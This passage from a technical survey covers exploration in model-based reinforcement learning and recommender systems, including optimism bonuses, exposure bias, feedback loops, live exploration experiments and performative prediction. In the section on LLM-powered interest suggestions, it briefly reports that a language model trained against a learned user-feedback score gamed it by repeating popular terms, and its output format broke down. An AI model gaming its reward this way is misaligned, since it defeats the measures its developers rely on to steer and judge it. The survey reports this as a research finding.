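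Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. They tried three choices of ν: small random disturbances around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. In the hovering task, the iterative method did well with all three, while fitting the model once worked with only one of them in each test. The iterative method eventually hovered better than the expert, whose model was accurate only close to the hover position. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm improved at first, then levelled off. The results were similar for a harder manoeuvre, in which the helicopter circles a point with its nose towards the centre.

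Under this guarantee, if the planner works and ν covers a good policy, then after enough rounds either the algorithm has found a good policy or no model in the class fits the pooled data. An engineer whose controller still fails at that point needs a better class of models. But the algorithm relies on ν to cover the states that a good policy visits. In Sutton's maze, it would be guaranteed to find the shortcut only if ν included the squares leading to it.

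### Three ways to plan with an uncertain model

A system without a good ν has to work out for itself where to explore. Many methods therefore learn a whole distribution over models, for example with an ensemble or with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. Write J(π, f) for the reward that policy π would earn if f were the true model. The system can then choose its policy in three ways:

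- Greedy planning maximises J(π, f) for the average model, or averages J(π, f) over all the models.
- Thompson sampling draws one model at random and maximises J(π, f) for that model throughout the episode.
- Optimism maximises J(π, f) over both the policy and the set of models that the data leave plausible.

Suppose a robot knows a route worth 5 and has never crossed a certain bridge. It assigns a 30% probability to models in which the bridge holds and the route over it is worth 8, and a 70% probability to models in which the bridge is closed and the route is worth 0. Greedy planning values the bridge route at 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and never tries it. Thompson sampling tries it in 30% of episodes, so it takes about three episodes on average to find out whether the route works. Optimistic planning tries it immediately. Greedy planning accounts for the robot's uncertainty but gives no value to what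 the robot would learn. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) classes most model-based methods as greedy in this sense, including PILCO and PETS, two well-known methods that model their uncertainty.

Greedy planning often works, but it can fail when large actions are penalized. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) compared it with Thompson sampling and an optimistic method, H-UCRL, on a pendulum that the controller must swing upright. Without an action penalty, all three did equally well, because the randomness in the system produced enough varied data. With a penalty, a controller that does nothing receives zero reward, while small movements are penalized and bring no reward. Under a modest penalty, greedy planning found the swing-up in some runs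 but not others. In a harder task with a simulated running robot, H-UCRL learned fastest at every penalty, including zero, while larger penalties left both greedy planning and Thompson sampling stuck with poor policies.

This resembles the turn-off phenomenon in dual control, where a controller with an uncertain model takes little action and so gathers too little data to reduce the uncertainty. Action penalties are common in robotics because they reduce energy use and wear, so an engineer who adds one may unintentionally stop a robot from exploring.

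Optimistic exploration takes a lot of computation because the planner must search over models as well as policies. H-UCRL does this by adding an imaginary control for each state variable, which the planner uses to push the prediction for that variable to its most favourable plausible value. For a simulated humanoid with 21 real controls and 67 state variables, the planner would have to choose 88 numbers at every step.

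### SOMBRL

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid the search over models. Their method plans in the average model and maximises the sum, over the steps of an episode, of

r(x, u) + λ · ‖σ(x, u)‖,

where x is the state, u the action, σ the model's epistemic uncertainty about the next state, and λ a weight. With λ = 0 the method is greedy, and with a very large λ it ignores the task and only explores.

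They prove that, with a suitable λ, this sum is with high probability at least as large as the true reward of every policy. The argument is that a policy's reward in the average model can differ from its real reward only as far as the model is wrong along the way, and σ limits how wrong it can be. Maximising the sum is therefore a form of optimism. After N episodes, regret is at most of order

Γ^(3/2) · √N,

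where Γ measures how much N episodes could at most reveal about the system. If Γ grows slowly enough, average regret per episode goes to zero.

The proof assumes bounded rewards, Gaussian noise, continuous dynamics and policies, and a true system with the kind of smoothness encoded in the Gaussian process. The bound's usefulness depends heavily on Γ. For linear systems, Γ grows only as log N. For a standard general-purpose Gaussian process, it grows as (log N)^(d + 1), where d is the number of state variables and controls combined. For the humanoid, the exponent is 89, so the bound is uninformative for any feasible number of episodes. The theorem also does not cover the larger experiments, which use neural networks and tune λ automatically.

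In those experiments, Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to three existing methods. On tasks with short lists of numbers as input, the optimistic version did best throughout and solved two tasks with rare rewards where the greedy versions failed. On tasks with images as input, they added the bonus to Dreamer, a widely used world-model method. The two versions did about equally well on most tasks, but the optimistic one did better on a finger-spinning task and on the Atari game *Venture*, where plain Dreamer scored nothing. When the researchers added action penalties to two of the image tasks, plain Dreamer failed on both, as Curi and colleagues' results would suggest.

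They also trained a real remote-controlled car to park with a sliding turn, using a deliberately sparse reward. With the bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. Without it, the same method succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay still. In simulation with a more informative reward, the method performed about the same with and without the bonus, so the bonus matters mainly when the reward gives little guidance.

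### Optimistic World Models

SOMBRL depends on a good estimate of uncertainty, which is hard to get from a large network. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for one by revising an idea from adaptive control. Control theorists showed in the 1970s that certainty equivalence, which treats the best-fitting model as exact, can settle on a wrong model. When it does, the best reward that the wrong model predicts is always lower than the true model's best.

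In 1982, Kumar and Becker used this weakness to choose between models. Their rule picks the model p that maximises

α(t) · J*(p) + (1/t) · (log-probability of the observed transitions under p),

where J*(p) is the best reward possible under p, t is the number of steps so far and α(t) is a small weight. A decoy and the true model fit the new data equally well, so the reward term favours the true one. The weight must shrink to zero, or the rule would go on accepting models that are attractive and wrong about the data. It must also shrink more slowly than 1/t, so that the reward term eventually outweighs any lucky fit that the decoy had at the start.

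Mete and colleagues apply this to neural networks by adding a term to the model's training objective. The system generates simulated experience as usual, and the added term slightly raises the probability the model assigns to transitions that led to more reward than expected. Another term keeps the predictions from becoming too certain. In their timing test, training Dreamer this way took 138 minutes instead of 115.

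On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the mean score rose from 97% of human level to 153%. This average is misleading because about 54 of the 55 percentage points come from two games, *Krull* and *Up N Down*, while the other 24 together add less than two points. On *Krull*, the mean doubled while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very good runs explain the gain. The evidence is better for control tasks with sparse rewards, where the method improved on Dreamer in two versions of a swing-up problem. On most other control tasks, it performed similarly to Dreamer.

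The researchers used a constant weight of 0.0001, although the theory requires a shrinking one, and they have not proved that the neural version converges. A weight of 0.1 did badly in the swing-up task they used to test settings. The method probably also helps less before the system has found any reward, because it has no rewarding outcome to bias the model toward, whereas an uncertainty bonus works without any reward. On the game *Freeway*, Dreamer scored zero with and without the change, while another world model, STORM, improved from zero to an average of 6.4 with it.

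### Cutting simulated rollouts short

Other methods avoid uncertainty. Small errors accumulate over a *rollout*, which is a sequence of simulated steps. If each step has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, 95% of five-step rollouts stay realistic, but only 37% of 100-step rollouts do. *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) describes a simple remedy called MBPO, which starts many short rollouts from states the system has actually visited. MBPO often matched the best model-free methods with a tenth of the data.

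A fixed rollout length is too long where the model is poor and shorter than necessary where it is good. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) stops each rollout when the model's epistemic uncertainty at the current step passes a threshold, or when the uncertainty accumulated since the start of the rollout passes a second threshold. This uncertainty is estimated from the disagreement within an ensemble. Ordinary noise doesn't end a rollout, because the policy has to cope with noise in reality too.

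A small one-wheeled robot, the Mini Wheelbot, reportedly learned to race with this method from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly beat a conventional controller. The region where the model is judged reliable typically grows as more data arrive, so later rollouts can run further. The same reliability test can support safety filters, which replace dangerous actions before the robot takes them.

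SOMBRL thus rewards a policy for entering the states where Frauenknecht and colleagues end the simulation. Both choices make sense, because a simulated step in an uncertain region is poor evidence of how much reward a policy will get, while a real step there supplies the missing data. They conflict because the policy trained in simulation is usually also the one that collects real data. If its simulations always stop at the edge of the known region, it gets no training in crossing that edge, and the region grows only through noise, mistakes and imperfect predictions. That may be enough for a racing robot, which gets feedback all along the track, but it would not be enough in Sutton's maze, where the agent has no reason to go near the shortcut.

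The same choice determines the sign of the uncertainty term. Adding λ‖σ‖ to the reward gives an optimistic estimate of a policy's value, and subtracting it gives a cautious one. Optimism suits a system that will collect more data and correct itself, while caution suits a policy that has to work immediately. A system could train one policy to collect data and another to serve customers. But both would depend on the same uncertainty estimate. If all members of an ensemble agree on a wrong prediction, the rollout continues and the bonus is zero.

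### Objective mismatch

A world model usually learns to predict as accurately as possible, while the policy learns to earn reward. Researchers call the gap between these aims *objective mismatch*. For example, a model of a robot arm might predict every shadow correctly but often be wrong about whether the gripper holds the cup. It may have a lower error per pixel than a model that gets the cup right and the shadows wrong, but it is far less useful for planning. Errors can even be harmless, as when a model overstates every policy's reward by 20% and still ranks the policies correctly.

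A model's accuracy also depends on the states in which it is tested. In the helicopter experiments, a model fitted once could have low error on its training data and still produce a policy that flew the helicopter badly, because the new policy reached states outside that data.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in seven current world models for robots, which generate video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. They ran the same policies in each world model and in a reference simulator. They chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply from one scene to the other, for example because an object had moved by a few centimetres. The world models understated the change in 95% of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models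 predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

The model that best tracked differences in overall success between policies was hardly better than chance at tracking which stage of the task they failed at. Its correlations were 0.60 for success and 0.05 for stages, compared with 0.94 and 0.90 when the researchers repeated the reference runs. The study evaluated policies but did not train any, so it doesn't measure how much such errors harm learning. But a system that used one of these models to choose its next experiments would often have no reason to collect data where its policy actually fails.

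One response is to train the model only to predict reward, not to reproduce the states. Janner notes that such models work well where the inputs are too complex for conventional planning. They may be less useful if the task changes, since they can ignore anything that has not yet affected the reward. Mete and colleagues point out that their own training objective also addresses the mismatch, because it explicitly weighs accuracy against reward.

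### When the world changes

Most of these guarantees assume that the real system stays the same. When a motor wears out, for example, old data no longer describes it accurately. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee et al., 2026) shows that the usual uncertainty estimate doesn't account for such changes. A Gaussian process with plenty of old data in some region gives low uncertainty there, however much the system has changed since. An uncertainty bonus then steers the agent to other regions, so the model's errors in this one aren't corrected.

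Their remedy is to discard old data, either by emptying the store at regular intervals or by keeping only the most recent episodes. If the store holds up to p episodes, regret over N episodes is at most of order

N · √(γₚ³/p) + γₚ · p^(3/2) · P,

apart from logarithmic factors. P is the total amount by which the system changes, and γₚ plays the same role as Γ above. The left-hand term falls as p grows, because more data make a better model. The other term rises, because more of the data are out of date. If γₚ is treated as constant, the best p is proportional to √(N/P), so a system that changes four times as much should keep half as many episodes.

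Iten and colleagues repeated the parking experiment while gradually reducing the car's maximum throttle from the 14th episode. Until then, plain SOMBRL had performed as well as the version that emptied its data store, but after 30 episodes only the latter could still park. The neural-network versions of their methods also periodically move the weights partway towards new random values, so some of the benefit may come from restored plasticity. Discarding data seems to help on its own, though, because it also improved results on a simulated pendulum with a Gaussian process, which has no network weights to reset.

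Discarding data also restores exploration. Once the records of a neglected region are gone, the model becomes uncertain about it again and the bonus returns, much as Sutton's √n bonus grows with time. Dyna-Q+ is more selective, since it keeps its old records and retests the moves it has neglected longest. The experiments with weakening motors resemble Sutton's blocked maze, because the agent meets the change as soon as it acts. Iten and colleagues did not test the equivalent of a new shortcut, where the system improves in a region the agent has stopped visiting.

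## Exploration in recommender systems

A recommender can neglect a good item, as Sutton's agent neglected the shortcut, because it has no data indicating that the item is good. Its catalogue may hold millions of items, so most users never see most of them. Its data also come from people, who respond to an item's position on the page as well as to the item itself, and who may leave if the system experiments too much.

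### Where an item can drop out of the data

Large recommenders choose in stages, because scoring every item for every visitor would take too long. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe one that serves billions of users. A recommendation passes through it roughly as follows:

1. A model picks a few hundred candidates for the user from a pool of 10 million items, the most popular of the previous 48 hours. It can't pick an item outside the pool.
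2. A separate ranking system orders these candidates, along with candidates from other sources. An item with a low predicted value ends up far down the list.
3. The user sees the top of the list. Items further down get few looks or none.
4. The user responds to an item or ignores the whole page.
5. The log supplies the training data for the next model. In Chen and colleagues' dataset, a page counts only if the user responded to something on it, and each user contributes at most 500 pages.

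Suppose the camping shop used such a system, and its training data contained no clicks on the folding kettle. Visitors may have seen the kettle and ignored it, or the first stage may never have picked it. If the shop keeps only the clicks, it can't tell these cases apart. *Exposure bias* is the distortion that comes from showing some items more than others. *Selection bias* arises because users tend to click or rate things they already expect to like.

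The remedy depends on the stage at which an item drops out. Shuffling the ranked list gives low-ranked items a chance to be shown, but it doesn't help items that the first stage never picks.

The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how these biases build on each other. Uneven data lead to uneven recommendations, which lead users to produce more uneven data. Some biases can grow even without the recommender. If people tend to copy the majority, for example, popular items attract more good ratings, which makes the majority look larger to the next user.

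### Correcting clicks for exposure

Suppose the shop shows item A 900 times and gets 90 clicks, and shows item B 100 times and gets 20 clicks. A recommender that ranks items by total clicks puts A far ahead, even though visitors clicked on A in only 10% of its displays and on B in 20%. If the shop shows only the item with the most clicks, it will show A forever, and A's lead will keep growing.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects for this by giving more weight to clicks on items that the shop rarely showed. The *propensity* p is the probability with which the system chose the item that it logged. Over N visits, the estimated click rate of an item is

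(1/N) × the sum of r/p over the visits in which the shop showed that item,

where r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. N includes the visits in which the shop showed something else. The estimate is right on average because an item with propensity p appears in a fraction p of visits, and dividing by p cancels that fraction.

If the shop chose A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1 on each of 1,000 visits, A's 90 clicks count as 90/0.9 = 100 and B's 20 clicks count as 20/0.1 = 200. Dividing by the 1,000 visits gives estimated click rates of 10% for A and 20% for B, the same as clicks divided by displays.

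The two methods produce different estimates when the propensity depends on the visitor. Suppose 500 of the visitors are hikers and 500 are families, and the shop showed B to 80 of the hikers and 20 of the families. All 20 clicks on B came from hikers. B's propensity for hikers was 80/500 = 0.16, so its clicks count as 20/0.16 = 125, and its estimated rate over all visitors is 12.5%. The simple rate of 20% was too high because the shop had mostly shown B to the people who liked it. If both groups clicked on A at a rate of 10%, A's estimate stays at 10%, and B's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

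The correction makes the estimates for rarely shown items noisy. In the version where every visitor had the same propensities, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for A and 4.4 for B, because each click on B counts ten times. A click on an item with a propensity of 0.001 would count a thousand times.

The method fails completely for the kettle, which the shop never showed. The sum for the kettle has no terms, so its estimated click rate is zero under any choice of weights, whether the true rate is 1% or 30%. A greedy recommender creates this problem for nearly its whole catalogue, because it shows each visitor one item with probability 1 and every other item with probability 0.

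Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, point out that the method needs a system that chooses items at random, could show any item and accurately logs each item's probability of being shown (its propensity), which is hard to achieve in practice. In a system with several stages, an item's propensity depends on all of them, so random choice in the ranking stage is not enough if the candidate stage is deterministic. Random choice is also hard to scale, because if a platform with 10 million items picked 1% of its displays completely at random, each item would get an average of one random display per billion displays.

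Recommenders still use such weights in training. The system that Chen and colleagues describe weights each logged choice by the new policy's probability of making it, divided by the old policy's. This lets the new policy learn from the old one's log, but only about choices the old policy made.

### How equally good items get unequal exposure

Correcting for exposure matters even when all items are equally good. Suppose a shop sells two tents, and 10% of the visitors who see either tent click on it. The shop starts each tent with one imaginary click, then chooses which tent to show at random, with probability proportional to each tent's clicks so far.

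This process is a *Pólya urn*. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each ball stands for a click, and drawing a colour stands for showing that tent. A display without a click adds no ball, which slows the process but doesn't change its long-run behaviour.

After the first click, the leading tent has two of the three balls. The probability that red gets both of the first two clicks is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that black gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one click each. Likewise, after any number of clicks, every possible split is equally likely. Red's share of the displays eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. In half of all shops that ran this process, one tent would end up with more than three quarters of the displays.

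Starting each tent with more imaginary clicks makes extreme splits less likely. With ten each, about two thirds of shops would end up giving the first tent a share between 39% and 61%. But collecting more data by the same rule does not bring the split back to 50%. The shop loses no clicks, because the tents are equally good, but the maker of the tent with the smaller share loses sales, and anyone who judges quality by the number of clicks wrongly concludes that one tent is better.

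*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses this urn to analyse software that decides where to send police patrols. Each ball represents a recorded crime in one of two districts, and each day an officer visits a district with probability equal to its share of the balls. If crime is equally common in both, the long-run split of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on the initial records. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second district. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, which would mean a split of about 48% to 52%.

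For a shop that wants clicks, showing only the better item is the right outcome, so the same urn that fails as a policing rule would eventually succeed as a recommender. It can be very slow, though. Ignoring chance, if two items with click rates of 10% and 11% start with one click each, the weaker one still gets about 22% of displays when the better one reaches a million clicks. The urn works faster when the click rates differ more. If the shop had shown A and B in proportion to their clicks, starting from 90 and 20 clicks, B would have caught up after about 5,000 more displays.

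Police also learn about crime from residents' reports, which don't depend on where the patrols went. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model used only the officers' own records, it sent nearly all patrols there. If residents' reports are given equal weight, the paper's formula implies about 60%. The reports therefore removed most of the error, although the simulation assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

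The correction discards a larger share of the records from the district that police visit more. If 90% of patrols go there, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other district. This is a randomized version of inverse-propensity weighting. Applied to the shop's log, it would keep about 9 of A's 90 clicks and 18 of B's 20, which gives the correct ratio of 1 to 2.

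A shop that displayed items in proportion to these corrected counts would eventually give A one third of displays and B two thirds. It would get clicks on 16.7% of displays instead of the 20% it could get by showing only B, but it would keep collecting data on A.

### What simulated users build in

Urns leave out personal taste, so researchers have also simulated whole communities of users. The results depend heavily on how the simulated users choose.

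In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items every round. They compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one given each user's true tastes. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds without data-based recommendations, and then ran for 50 rounds. In the other, they had ten such rounds and then retrained in each of the remaining 90.

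The researchers measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they were trained repeatedly, it rose above that level for all four recommenders and kept rising, but the value users got from their choices did not rise to match. Users who got less value tended to have more overlap.

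These users know, on average, 98% of an item's value before they choose it, so they learn very little from recommendations. The recommender affects their choices mainly through rank. Each user multiplies an item's known value by n^(−0.8), where n is its position in the list, and chooses the item with the highest result. A user will choose the tenth item over the first only if its known value is more than six times as high. People who know little about most items might gain more from recommendations and also depend on them more. The two versions also differ in how much data the recommenders had before they started to influence users, so the number of retrainings may not explain the whole difference.

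Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 MovieLens users. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users accepted recommended films and the recommenders retrained on the enlarged data. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell. The recorded tastes of men and women also became more alike. Women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, moved further from their original profiles than men did.

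In this simulation, the chance that a user accepts a film depends only on its rank. A user who hates horror films is as likely to accept one at the top of the list as a user who loves them, so users can't correct a bad recommendation by ignoring it. This makes a shift in the profiles almost inevitable. Mansoury and colleagues say that the shift is in the system's record of users' tastes, not in the tastes themselves. Chaney and colleagues note that MovieLens itself recommends films to its users, so the starting data are not neutral.

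In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) also model changes in users' interests, because recommendations can influence what people like. Their theoretical analysis separates the effect of these changes from the effect of the recommender's choices, and they propose ways to slow the feedback loop's degeneration. But such a model has to assume how interests respond to what people see, so it can't show whether real interests drift.

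Jadidinejad and colleagues used real readers' clicks instead of simulated choices, taken from a log of randomly chosen news articles on Yahoo's front page. To imitate a deployed recommender, they went through one day of the log and kept a record only if the recommender would have picked the article the reader saw. The recommender learned from each record they kept. They then trained new recommenders on 80% of these records and tested them on the other 20%.

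The table gives the test scores of two standard methods, BPR and WARP, which learn to rank clicked items above others. A score of 1 would mean the articles readers clicked were always at the top of the list. "With exploration" means the deployed system picked articles at random, with higher probabilities for those it rated more highly.

| System that collected the data | New BPR | New WARP | New BPR, with exploration | New WARP, with exploration |
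|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.212 | 0.228 |
| BPR | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| WARP | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.583 | 0.584 |

Jadidinejad and colleagues emphasise that BPR beats WARP on data collected by BPR but loses on random data. These differences are small compared with the 95% confidence intervals, which are mostly between ±0.025 and ±0.1. The difference between the rows is much larger. A method that scores about 0.23 on random data scores over 0.8 on data from a recommender that doesn't explore, because that recommender showed only a narrow range of articles, which makes the clicked ones easy to predict. An engineer who saw only the score of 0.85 would greatly overestimate how well the system predicts its readers' preferences.

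The same effect makes it hard to judge exploration by such scores. Each system was tested on data drawn from its own log, and exploration makes that test harder by including more varied articles. The lower scores with exploration, which Jadidinejad and colleagues interpret as a loss of performance, may partly reflect a more realistic test.

### Live experiments on the value of exploration

Exploration might help users by supplying data that improve later recommendations for everyone, and by introducing individual users to things they turn out to like. Chen and colleagues tested the second effect on their platform with two methods that make recommendations more varied.

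The first method was an entropy bonus. The second multiplied the reward for a successful recommendation if the item came from a topic the user had not interacted with in the past seven days. An extended version of the second method also marked these successes in the user's history so that the model could use them.

Before the live tests, the researchers compared the methods on logged data. Accuracy measures how well the top 50 recommendations match what users later chose. Diversity is the chance that two recommended items belong to different topics. The last column shows how often a recommendation is both successful and from a topic new to the user.

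| Method | Accuracy | Diversity | Successful surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Extra reward for new topics | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Extra reward and marked history | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

The entropy bonus and the extra reward raised diversity by the same amount, but only the extra reward increased the number of successful surprises, by 19%, or by 24% with the marked history. The extra reward also reduced accuracy less, by 10% compared with 24% for the entropy bonus.

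In the live tests, the entropy bonus did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of user enjoyment, and the stronger version did slightly worse than the weaker one. The extra reward improved the measure significantly. Over six weeks, users in the extra-reward group interacted with more topics each week than the control group, and the difference grew. Marking the history improved enjoyment further. It also led users to return on more days, and more of the casual users, who were active on one to four days in a fortnight, became core users.

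Chen and colleagues suggest that users benefit from successful surprises rather than from variety itself. Another live test complicates this explanation. When the researchers rewarded items from new content providers instead of new topics, successful surprises of that kind also rose in the logged data, but enjoyment did not change. The kind of surprise therefore seems to matter, but a handful of variants on one platform is too little evidence to establish which kinds help.

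Like inverse-propensity weighting, their method gives no extra reward to an item that nobody has seen, because it only multiplies rewards already in the log. It helps users discover topics already in the log but doesn't help the system discover new items.

The value of discovering items is harder to measure because the control group also benefits from the discoveries. Suppose the shop sends half its visitors to a version that shows random items in 5% of displays, and both versions learn from the same log. At first, visitors click on 7% of recommendations. The random displays reveal that the kettle is popular, both versions start to recommend it, and the click rate on ordinary recommendations rises to 10%. If visitors click on only 2% of the random items, the exploring version gets clicks on 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 2% = 9.6% of displays, while the control version gets 10%. Exploration therefore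 appears to lower the click rate by 0.4 percentage points, although both versions get many more clicks than they would have without it.

Regular A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or negative effects on engagement. In these tests, the control version can learn from the exploring version's data and recommend the items it discovers. An experimenter can prevent this by splitting the items as well as the users, so that each half of the users sees a different half of the catalogue and each version learns only from its own data. The experimenter can then compare how many items in each half find an audience, and test separately whether a wider choice of such items keeps users on the platform.

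The design limits each visitor to half of the catalogue during the test, and exploration may be worth more or less in a full catalogue than in half of one. But the design measures a benefit that a test splitting only the users would miss, however long it ran.

### The cost to users

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, directly measured how much exploration reduces users' satisfaction in the short term. They asked over 600 people to choose a film from an invented streaming service. According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, each person saw a panel of five recommendations based on a shortlist of films they were considering. The researchers filled zero to five of the places with random films, depending on the group.

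When recommendations included one or two random films, people's ratings of their relevance, helpfulness and transparency did not differ significantly. With more random films, people rated the recommendations significantly worse on all three and interacted with them much less. Exploration can therefore defeat its own purpose, because a film that people don't look at yields little information about their tastes.

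The researchers chose films at random to find out how much harm exploration could do, so choosing films more carefully should do less harm. But each of the six groups had only about 100 people, so a small loss could easily go undetected, and such a loss could still matter to a platform with millions of users. The participants also made a single choice on a service they had no reason to return to, so the study can't show whether people would gradually leave a service that kept showing them random films.

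The result does suggest a practical advantage of showing several items at once. The camping shop makes one recommendation per visit, so when it tests the kettle, it can't recommend anything else. A service with five places can test one item and still show four that it expects the user to like. However, if the test item always appears last, fewer people will notice it, and the service has to allow for this when it interprets the clicks.

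### Exploring over a series of recommendations

Testing a user's interest sometimes takes more than one recommendation. A user might start to enjoy jazz only after several good recommendations, so one ignored album would be weak evidence about whether a longer introduction would have worked. Zhu and Van Roy (2023) apply deep exploration to such cases in *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems*.

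Their simplest example has two genres, one of which gradually satisfies the user. The user gives no feedback until they are satisfied, which takes an unbroken series of recommendations from the right genre. If the series has ten steps, a system that picks a genre at random each time succeeds in about one visit in a thousand (1/2¹⁰). A system that picks one genre and keeps to it for the whole visit succeeds half the time, and a failure shows that the other genre is the right one.

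Zhu and Van Roy's method does this by keeping one random draw for the whole visit, like the Thompson sampler in the deep-sea grid. They report large improvements over existing methods in realistic simulators, but they did not test the method on real users, who might leave if shown ten recommendations from a genre they dislike.

*Aggressive Exploration in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Better Recommendations* (Shi, Wang and Jing, 2025) presents a method that learns from a fixed log and treats uncertainty as a reason to recommend an item. Offline methods usually penalize uncertainty. The method did well on three existing datasets, including strongly biased ones. Like other optimistic methods, it suits a shop that keeps retraining on new clicks better than one that deploys a policy once.

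### Language models that suggest new interests

The methods described so far all learn what to try from the platform's own records. A language model also has general knowledge from its training text. It might suggest videos about camp stoves to someone who watches videos about hiking and cooking, even if no user with that history has seen one.

*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google DeepMind and YouTube in which a language model reads a summary of the user's history and proposes new interests. The ordinary recommender then picks specific items that match those interests.

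The difficulty was finding suggestions that were new to users but that they would also like. The researchers first tried to train a single language model to do both, using reinforcement learning with a score learned from user feedback. Instead, the model learned to exploit the score by repeating popular terms such as "toys". After 5,000 training steps, only 2% of its answers were in the required format, down from over 99%.

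The revised system divides the work between two models. One generates many varied suggestions, and the other, trained on the reactions of many users, scores them. The system uses the suggestions with the highest scores. Because the first model is no longer trained to raise the score, it can't learn to exploit the second model's errors, and its suggestions stay varied. The system can still choose a suggestion because the second model overrates it.

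In live experiments, the system increased the number of active users and raised satisfaction, measured by what people watched. It also did better on novelty and quality than the platform's existing exploration methods. These included a neural linear bandit, which applies a bandit rule to the features a deep network has learned.

Such a system can propose an interest for which the log has no data, which reweighting the log cannot do. But exposure bias can return at later steps. The scoring model was trained on reactions to things the platform had already shown, so its scores for unfamiliar interests are guesses. The ordinary recommender also still chooses the items. If the language model suggests camp cooking, the recommender may pick the most popular stove every time and never show the kettle.

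## Systems that change the people or world they learn from

If seeing the kettle makes people want one, the camping shop's random displays change visitors' preferences as well as measure them. The shop then has to find out how each policy would affect its visitors, which it usually can't do without running the policy.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Some performative predictions make themselves more likely to come true. For example, a lender who predicts that a borrower will default can charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves less likely to come true, as when a network operator predicts congestion and reroutes traffic to avoid it.

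Their framework uses a *distribution map* D, which gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear when model θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a record z, its *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ).

A change in θ alters both the predictions and the records that test them, so there are two different senses in which a model can be best:

- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest average loss of all models on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so it is a fixed point of the loop.
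- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which means that each model faces the data it would itself produce.

The map has no memory. A given model always produces the same distribution, whichever models ran before it.

### When retraining settles

Suppose the shop forecasts weekly kettle sales and displays the kettle more prominently when the forecast is high. Average sales are 10 + 0.5 × the forecast, and each week the shop adopts the latest average as its new forecast. If the first forecast is 0, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and later forecasts approach 20. A forecast of 20 produces average sales of 20, so retraining no longer changes it.

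With 1.2 in place of 0.5, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they would grow without limit if the shop never ran out of customers. A fixed point still exists, at −50, but each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from it by 1.2.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters θ change by a distance δ, the data distribution moves by at most εδ. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change, so this shift in the data changes the slope by at most βεδ. The loss curves upwards in θ by at least γ, so its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)δ. When εβ/γ is below 1, every retraining brings the model closer to the fixed point. For half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε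 < 1, as in the kettle example.

Without this curvature, retraining isn't guaranteed to settle, because a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of its range to the other. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a straight-line loss in which retraining moves the model between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

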